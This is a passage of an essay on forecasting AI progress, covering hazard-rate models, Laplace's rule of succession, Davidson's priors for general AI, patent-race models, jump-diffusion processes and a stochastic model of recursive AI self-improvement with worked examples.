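None of these forecasters could measure how far away a proof was. In 1989, Brian Conrey proved that at least two-fifths of the function's relevant zeros lie where Riemann expected them, but the remaining three-fifths doesn't measure the distance to a proof. Even showing that the share is 100% would not prove the hypothesis, because infinitely many exceptions can make up 0% of an infinite set.

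In October 2026, AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that rules out zeros in part of the region where Riemann expected none. Human experts worked through the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). It now looks like the last step before the full result, but at the time nobody could say whether the rest would take weeks or decades.

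Some people responded to the November proof by suggesting that the problem must have been easier than expected. Häggström quotes the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who accepted this but added that finding much better AI algorithms might also be easier than expected. One early proof isn't enough to tell whether the problem was easier or the AI was stronger than expected. A forecaster could learn more from how many other well-known conjectures AI solves and how many it tries but fails to solve, but companies mostly publish the successes.

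### A constant chance of success

When there is no gap to follow, a forecaster can work with the hazard rate, written λ. Divide the remaining time T into many short steps. The chance that nothing happens in a step of length Δ is 1 − λΔ, and multiplying these chances over all the steps gives e^(−λT). So:

chance of success by the deadline = 1 − e^(−λT)

In July 2025, the Manifold market *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* stood at 31%. With four and a half years left, this implies a hazard rate of −ln(0.69)/4.5, or about 8% a year. At that rate, the forecast should fall as the deadline approaches without a solution, to 25% after one year, 19% after two and 4% with six months left. It falls because less time is left, not because the problem has become harder.

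On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to another Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow (De Toffoli and Duede, *After Math*, 2026). The formula gives a 9% chance of a success that early.

If the hazard rate is constant, the present is always the most likely moment for a result to arrive, because it can arrive later only if it hasn't arrived already. Early success can therefore have a substantial probability even when the median is far in the future. The Metaculus forecast of July 2025 gave a one-in-four chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by June 2030, which implies a constant hazard rate of about 6% a year until then. At that rate, the chance of a proof by November 20, 2026, was about 8%, the same as Christiano's figure for Olympiad gold, even though the forecast's median was more than 17 years too late.

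A median of 2035 in mid-November 2026 implies a hazard rate of about 8% a year, or a little under 1% for any 40-day window. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude, asked about an effort like Alpöge's over 40 days, answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Alpöge's timeline runs from October 6 to November 16. Claude later said its biggest mistake was not considering why anyone would ask such a specific question. A forecaster asked an oddly specific question should raise the probability that the event has already happened.

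News can also raise the hazard rate suddenly. According to Mowshowitz, within about a week of the Riemann proof, the market price for resolving P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. P versus NP is another Millennium problem. Traders also gave a 16% chance of a resolution within the next 37 days, which implies a hazard rate of 1.7 a year. If that rate continued through 2027, the chance of a resolution before 2028 would be about 85%. Mowshowitz thought the 16% was too high and the odds for 2029 and later too low. Converting prices for different deadlines to hazard rates makes such inconsistencies easy to find.

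### When the hazard rate is unknown

The July 2025 forecast for the Riemann hypothesis doesn't fit a constant rate. From about 6% a year until 2030, the implied rate falls to 3% until the median date in 2044 and to about 2% after that. Prices in Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* have the same shape, with a rate of about 18% a year in 2027 and 2028 and 9% a year from 2029 to 2039. (Traders also gave "before 2032" a higher chance than "before 2033", which can't be right.)

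Uncertainty about the rate is enough to produce this decline, even if the rate itself never changes. Suppose a problem is equally likely to have a rate of 50% or 2% a year, so the average is 26%. After four years without a solution, the 2% rate is nearly seven times as likely as the 50% rate, and the average has dropped to 8%.

In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how much to learn from such a record. Treat each year as a trial with an unknown chance p of success, and assume at the start that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. N failures in a row have a probability of (1 − p)^N, so high values of p lose nearly all their weight. The average of p is then:

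chance of success on the next trial = 1/(N + 2)

Laplace's *rule of succession* adds one success and one failure to the record, as if they had happened before it began. For the Riemann hypothesis, with 166 failed years from 1860 to 2025, the rule gives a 1/168 chance, or 0.6%, of success in 2026. The Metaculus forecasters' rate was about ten times as high, presumably because they took AI into account, which the rule leaves out.

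Tom Davidson applied the rule to general AI in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. He defined general AI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. If researchers started trying at the Dartmouth conference of 1956, they had failed for 64 years by the end of 2020. The chance of another 16 failures is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Most of the terms cancel, leaving 65/81, or 80%. So Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of general AI by the end of 2036.

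Davidson thought this was too high because of the rule's starting point. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that by the same rule, the people at Dartmouth should have given general AI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. If they had counted days instead of years as trials, the one-year chance would have been 99.7%.

### Davidson's four inputs

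Davidson's generalization makes the hidden choices in Laplace's rule explicit:

- The *first-trial probability*, 1/X, is the chance of success on the first trial.
- The number of *virtual successes*, v, determines how slowly failures lower that chance.
- The start date determines how many failures, n, there have been.
- The definition of a trial can be a calendar year or a given percentage increase in research effort or computing power.

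Together they give:

chance of success on the next trial = 1/(X + n/v)

Laplace's rule has X = 2 and v = 1. If X is 100, then 100 failures lower the chance of success on the next trial from 1/100 to 1/200 when v is 1, but only to 1/110 when v is 10. Davidson preferred v = 1, which gives about a 50% chance of success within the first X trials. His central choice of X = 300 therefore implies that someone in 1956 should have given about even odds to general AI within 300 years.

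The next table gives the chance of general AI between 2021 and 2036 with yearly trials and v = 1.

| Start date | X = 2 (Laplace) | X = 100 | X = 300 | X = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 17% | 8% | 4% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 20% | 9% | 4% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 43% | 12% | 5% | 1.5% |

One objection to the method is that nobody can say when serious attempts began. They could be counted from around 1945, when the first digital computers were built, or from 2000, when modern methods arguably started a new era. The table shows that the start date matters a great deal for Laplace's rule but little once the first-trial probability is low. Starting in ancient times would add thousands of failures, so Davidson reduced the weight of early years in proportion to world population or economic growth.

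The first-trial probability is a bigger problem. Davidson estimated it from the histories of ambitious technologies, inventions that transformed work, and mathematical conjectures, and settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. The resulting probability changes sixfold over that range, and Davidson says that choosing the comparisons is highly subjective. Someone who would have given even odds in 1956 to success within a century gets 9% by 2036, and the 64 failures are weak evidence against those initial odds.

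His central estimate rose from 4% to 8% when he defined trials as percentage increases in research effort, and to 15% when he used computing power instead. He expected both to grow quickly, so the years to 2036 would contain many more trials. In his final estimate, he gave each of the three definitions an initial weight of 30% and the remaining 10% to general AI being impossible. This produced an 8% chance of general AI by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

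Davidson designed the estimate as a starting point for someone who knew only how much effort had gone into AI and that the effort had not yet succeeded. It is now mainly of historical interest. With yearly trials and X = 300, the years 2021 to 2026 count as six more failures, which lower the estimated chance of success by 2036 from 4.2% to 2.6%. In those same years, AI went from failing at school olympiads to proving the Riemann hypothesis. Davidson intended forecasters to add such evidence afterwards, but the method gives no rule for weighting it.

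### Races without memory

Suppose several companies are trying to prove the same conjecture and each has a constant hazard rate. The total rate Λ is the sum of the separate rates, and whenever a proof arrives, the chance that a given company found it is its share of the total. Its chance of being first before the deadline is:

(λ/Λ) × (1 − e^(−ΛT))

With rates of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 a year, the companies have a 50%, 33% and 17% chance of finishing first without a deadline. With a deadline two years away, the chances are 35%, 23% and 12%, and there is a 30% chance that nobody finishes in time.

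The economists Glenn Loury (1979) and Tom Lee and Louis Wilde (1980) built their models of patent races on this assumption. In Loury's model, a firm pays for its research at the start, so it invests less when it has more rivals because it is less likely to recover the money. In Lee and Wilde's model, a firm pays only while the race continues. More rivals shorten the race, which lowers the expected cost of a given rate of research, so each firm invests more.

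Past progress doesn't affect a company's chance of success in either model. A company that has worked on a problem for ten years has the same chance as one that started today and spends the same amount. The finish date also gives no evidence about who won. In the earlier example of two companies 48 and 54 months from general AI, by contrast, an early finish made it more likely that the leader had won. With Brownian motion, a company keeps the progress it has made, so a lead improves its chance of winning.

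Waiting times can help to tell the two models apart. An AI system that is 4 doublings from a threshold, with a drift of 2 doublings a year and a volatility of 0.8, as in the example from technology prices, takes two years on average to reach it. A constant hazard rate of 0.5 a year gives the same average but a very different spread.

| Success within | Constant hazard rate | Brownian motion |
|---|---|---|
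| 6 months | 22% | less than 0.1% |
| 1 year | 39% | 1% |
| 2 years | 63% | 56% |
| 4 years | 86% | more than 99% |

The standard deviation of the waiting time is two years with the constant rate and about seven months with Brownian motion. A forecaster with dates for many comparable milestones could check which figure is closer to the observed spread. But differences in difficulty between the milestones would widen that spread and make a steady process look memoryless.

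A long wait also means something different in each case. If two years pass without success, the chance of success in the third year is still 39% with a constant hazard rate. With Brownian motion, it is 88% for someone who can't see the current gap, because the gap is probably small by then. Under Laplace's rule, where the rate is unknown, every failure lowers the chance.

Evidence on whether partial results predict the winner would be even better. If teams that publish important steps finish first more often than their share of total effort would suggest, progress accumulates. The Riemann hypothesis offers some evidence that it does. Alpöge's timeline begins with an OpenAI announcement on October 6, and he describes his proof as a descendant of an older argument for a related problem. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, also reports that on the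 day of Alpöge's release, a colleague posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo. Readers using AI soon found problems in the draft, but any parts that hold up are progress that a constant hazard rate doesn't account for.

However, OpenAI's early lead did not bring it the full proof. Once a company publishes a step, its rivals can build on it, which raises every company's hazard rate and may leave the publisher with little advantage. For a conjecture like this, a forecaster could raise the total hazard rate with each published advance and divide it among the companies according to their current effort and the strength of their models, including unreleased ones.

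## A model in which AI research speeds itself up in discrete steps

An advance in AI research can bring the next advance closer, because better AI is also better at AI research. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a process in which advances arrive at random and each one raises the hazard rate for the next. It starts from a deterministic formula in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) for how fast AI might improve once it does all the research on itself.

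### The feedback law

In the formula, A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of effective research labor. Software quality improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ measures how much extra labor speeds up research, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, because more efficient software lets the same computers run more AI researchers. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if β is larger. Chan and colleagues write the condition for accelerating progress as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

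Existing estimates for three fields of AI research average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 1/1.31 = 0.763 times as long. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, roughly how long software improvements currently take to halve the computing power needed to train an AI of a given ability.

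| Doubling | Length in months | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 3.4 | 7.9 |
| Third | 2.6 | 10.6 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 14.1 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 17.3 |

After nine doublings, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. The doubling times shrink geometrically, as they do in some forecasts of automated coding, so infinitely many doublings take a total of 4.5/(1 − 0.763) = 19 months.

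Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite progress, and treats such an end date as a sign that something outside the model must take over before then. Chan and colleagues note that physical limits must eventually push r below 1. The end date is still useful to a forecaster because the model reaches even very high thresholds only shortly before it. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take 17.7 months, and if the formula still holds after that, any higher threshold is reached within the following six weeks.

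The 19 months begin only when AI does all AI research, so a forecaster who wants a calendar date has to add the time until full automation, which is very uncertain. In August 2026, AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, according to Chan and colleagues. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers estimate a roughly fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview, but says this is probably too high. Other models of the feedback give different waits. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues simulate full automation of software research with 5% automation in other sectors, and get infinite growth within six years.

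The estimate of λ also looks high. At 1.40, doubling the research labor would make research 2.6 times as fast. Ord explains that economists usually assume λ is at most 1, because people who do research at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With λ at 1 and β still at 1.01, growth would be almost exactly exponential and would have no end date. A new value of λ would probably change the estimate of β too, so this isn't a proper alternative estimate. Chan and colleagues warn that r may also be too high because computing power grew quickly in the years that the estimates cover, so some of the progress attributed to research labor may have come from larger computers.

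### When ideas arrive at random

Li and colleagues replace smooth growth with a series of ideas, each of which multiplies A by the same factor. Between ideas, the hazard rate is constant, as in the simplest model for conjectures. When an idea arrives, the rate rises in proportion to A^0.39. Nothing else changes A, so it rises in steps that come faster and faster.

Randomness doesn't affect whether there is an end date, because the process is certain to reach one if r is above 1 and never does if r is 1 or less. How much randomness affects the date depends on the size of the ideas. To compare sizes, Li and colleagues set the initial average growth rate of the logarithm of A to be the same for each size. At that rate, ideas that improve A by 1% arrive every two days on average, ideas that double it every 4.5 months, and ideas that multiply it by ten every 15 months.

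| Size of each idea | Average end date | 5–95% range | Chance of ending within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% improvement | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 | about 10⁻¹³ |
| 10% improvement | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 | 14% |
| Tenfold improvement | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 | 20% |

The sum of 19 months is therefore the average end date when each idea is a doubling. If each idea is a 1% improvement, the average end date is earlier because growth already speeds up during the first doubling, which takes about 4 months instead of 4.5.

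The end date is a sum of waiting times, and an exponential waiting time has a standard deviation equal to its mean. For doublings, the variances add up to 4.5² + 3.4² + 2.6² + … = 48, so the end date has a standard deviation of about 7 months. With 1% ideas, there are hundreds of short waits, and the longer and shorter ones mostly cancel out, so the standard deviation is about three weeks.

With tenfold ideas, the first wait averages 15 months out of a total of 25, so luck in that one wait can decide whether the process ends early or late. The first idea has a 28% chance of arriving within five months and a 13% chance of taking more than 30. The process ends early only if nearly all the important waits are short, which is quite likely with two or three of them and practically impossible with hundreds. One long wait near the start is enough to make it end late.

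The date is even harder to predict when ideas vary in size. Li and colleagues prove that, for a given average end date and current hazard rate, the spread is smallest when all ideas are equal. In one case they solve exactly, the logarithm of the improvement factor has an exponential distribution. With an average end date of 19 months, as in the doubling case, this raises the standard deviation from 7 months to about 9.

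Whether large ideas make an early end more likely depends on which measure of growth is held equal. Suppose A itself, rather than its logarithm, has the same average growth at the start. A tenfold idea adds nine times as much to A as a doubling does, but only 3.3 times as much to its logarithm. Tenfold ideas would therefore have to arrive every 58 months at first instead of every 15, and doublings every 6.5 months instead of every 4.5. The chance of an end within a year then falls to about 2% with doublings and 0.3% with tenfold ideas, so tenfold ideas make an early end less likely than doublings do. Under either choice, the standard deviation is 4% of the average with 1% ideas, 37% with doublings and 65% with tenfold ideas.

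Nobody has measured the step size. Li and colleagues treat it as a free parameter with no direct counterpart in data, and they call their numbers illustrations rather than forecasts. Model releases are a poor proxy for steps because one release usually combines many smaller improvements. Seventy 1% ideas amount to a doubling, and their total time varies far less than a single exponential wait. Counting them as one idea would make the end date look about eight times as uncertain as it is. The model also assumes that ideas are independent and never make AI worse, and it leaves out limits on computing power and data.

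### How much time is left

Suppose a forecaster knows r and the current hazard rate, and every idea is a doubling. The average time left is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, and the 5–95% range runs from 2.1 to 7.1 times that doubling time. At the start, this range is 9.7 to 31.9 months. After four doublings, when the next one takes 1.5 months on average, it is 3.3 to 10.8 months. The range is then a third as wide, but its upper end is still 3.3 times its lower end. Each idea shortens all future waits by the same factor, so the relative uncertainty stays the same.

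For Brownian motion with drift, uncertainty about the wait grows relative to its average length as the threshold gets nearer. In the earlier example of an AI that is 4 doublings short and gains 2 a year, the wait averages 24 months with a standard deviation of about 7 months, or 28% of the average. With one doubling left, the wait averages 6 months with a standard deviation of 3.4 months, or 57%.

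In Li and colleagues' model, the forecast end date moves later for as long as no doubling occurs. If three months pass without the first doubling, the average time left is still 19 months, so the forecast end date is three months later than before. When the first doubling occurs, the average time left drops to 14.5 months.

These rules also show how early people need to act. If a safety measure takes twelve months to prepare and must be ready in time with 95% probability, preparation has to start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. The example starts at 4.5 months, so preparation begun then would have only an 86% chance of finishing in time.

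The calculations so far assume that the forecaster knows r, which measures how strongly progress speeds itself up. But r is uncertain, and one of the three estimates has a 90% interval from 0.73 to 2.09. Li and colleagues fitted a distribution to this interval and calculated the end date for each value of r, leaving out the random arrival of ideas. Under this distribution, there is a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait is 17.3 months but the average is infinite, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten.

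The average is infinite because values of r just above 1 produce extremely long waits. The wait is inversely proportional to the growth exponent λ − β. Near zero, each successive range of exponents (from 0.02 down to 0.01, from 0.01 to 0.005, and so on) is half as likely as the one before but has waits twice as long. So each range adds about six months to the average in this example, and there are infinitely many ranges. The median hardly changes, because the ranges quickly become very improbable.

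The median of 17.3 months leaves out the 26% chance that r is 1 or less, in which case there is no end date. Including that possibility raises the median to about 27 months, so a forecaster who quotes a median should say whether it is conditional on progress accelerating.

For a milestone at a fixed level of capability, the average wait is finite. Even if r is exactly 1, ten doublings take 45 months. If the doubling times change as in the first table, ten doublings take about 8 months when r is 2.09 and about ten years when r is 0.73. The estimate of r therefore affects the predicted wait more than the random timing of ideas does, unless ideas are very large.

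### Telling acceleration from steady growth

Li and colleagues also calculated how many ideas an observer must see to tell accelerating progress from steady exponential growth, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. They assumed that the observer knows the initial hazard rate and exactly how fast it would rise under acceleration, and sees when every idea arrives.

| Size of each idea | Ideas needed | Average time until the decision | Time then left (5–95%) |
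|---|---|---|---|
| 1% improvement | 130 | 6.6 months | 9.4–10.8 months |
| 10% improvement | 30 | 11.4 months | 4.4–6.9 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 0.9–2.8 months |
| Tenfold improvement | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.1–0.6 months |

The first few waits contain little evidence, because steady and accelerating progress start at the same rate. With doublings, the second wait is only 24% shorter on average under acceleration, and chance can easily hide the difference. The gap between the rates grows with each idea, so the total evidence grows roughly with the cube of the number of ideas. Small ideas give many more waits before A has changed much. After 130 ideas that each raise A by 1%, A has increased less than fourfold, compared with 512-fold after nine doublings.

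A real forecaster would have a harder time. Li and colleagues expect the test to need about 1.6 times as many ideas if the initial rate is unknown, though they haven't proved this. Outsiders also see model releases and benchmark scores rather than individual ideas. Twenty months of METR's data on task time horizons fit both a steady doubling time and a shrinking one.

### Delays before deployment

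An idea speeds up research only once it is part of the AI that does the research. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. Li and colleagues add a fixed delay to the formula, so that today's research labor depends on software quality some months earlier. They find that any delay, however short, removes the end date, no matter how large r is.

With a three-month delay, the AI researchers working in the first three months run on software that existed before the period began. A finite workforce can make only finite progress in that time. The next three months begin with better software, but it still supports only a finite workforce, and the same is true of every later period. A can therefore become enormous by any fixed date, but not infinite.

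Growth is still faster than exponential. With r at 1.386 and a three-month delay, the number of doublings since the start eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, for example from twenty to forty. But the delay greatly slows growth at first. If research labor stays at its starting level for the first three months, ten doublings take about 33 months, compared with 15.5 months for smooth growth without a delay.

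Ord shows more generally that growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the *generation time*, the time needed to go once around the feedback loop, falls rapidly toward zero. Developers can shorten the generation time, for instance by improving an existing model after training instead of training a new one. A forecast should therefore account for how soon a better AI can start contributing to research, as well as how good it is.

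Using some of the AI workforce for other purposes, such as safety research, also slows the process. If half the workforce always does other work, the smooth formula's end date moves from 16.7 months to about 44. A constant share can only postpone the end date. To remove it at the central estimates, the share would have to rise with A, reaching 47% when A is ten times its starting level and 85% when A is a thousand times that level.

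### Jumps in finance

Finance has a simpler way to represent sudden changes. *Option Pricing When Underlying Stock Returns Are Discontinuous* (Merton, 1976) models a stock price as Brownian motion with occasional jumps. Ordinary news constantly moves the price a little, and important news arrives at random and moves it a lot at once. Unlike ideas in Li and colleagues' model, the jumps can go up or down and come at a constant average rate. A constant rate may be good enough for an AI race with a few months left, but over several doublings of capability it would miss the feedback that speeds up research.

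Merton found that an option seller can't account for jumps by using a higher volatility in the standard pricing formula, because no finite volatility would protect the seller against the losses. Forecasters who use implied volatility for Arena's rankings have a similar problem with model releases.

*First Passage Times of a Jump Diffusion Process* (Kou and Wang, 2002) studies when a path with jumps first reaches a threshold. A continuous path touches the threshold exactly, but a jump can carry the path past it by a distance called the *overshoot*. The reflection principle then fails, because a path that lands above the threshold is no longer equally likely to finish on either side of it. For most distributions of jump sizes, no formula is known for the chance of reaching the threshold by a deadline, so a forecaster has to simulate many paths.

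Exponentially distributed jump sizes are an exception. The overshoot then has the same exponential distribution however far below the threshold the path was before the jump. The reason is the same as for a constant hazard rate, where time already spent waiting doesn't change the distribution of the remaining wait. Kou and Wang used this property to derive formulas that a computer can convert into probabilities for any deadline.

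Suppose an AI is again 4 doublings short of a threshold and still gains 2 a year on average, but one comes from steady growth with a volatility of 0.8 and the other from upward jumps, which arrive once a year on average and add an average of one doubling each. Kou and Wang's formulas give a 39% chance that a jump carries the AI past the threshold, in which case it overshoots by an average of one doubling. On average, the AI has therefore gained about 4.4 doublings by the time it passes the threshold, which takes 2.2 years at 2 doublings a year, compared with 2 years without jumps. The jumps also raise the standard deviation of the wait from about seven months to more than a year.
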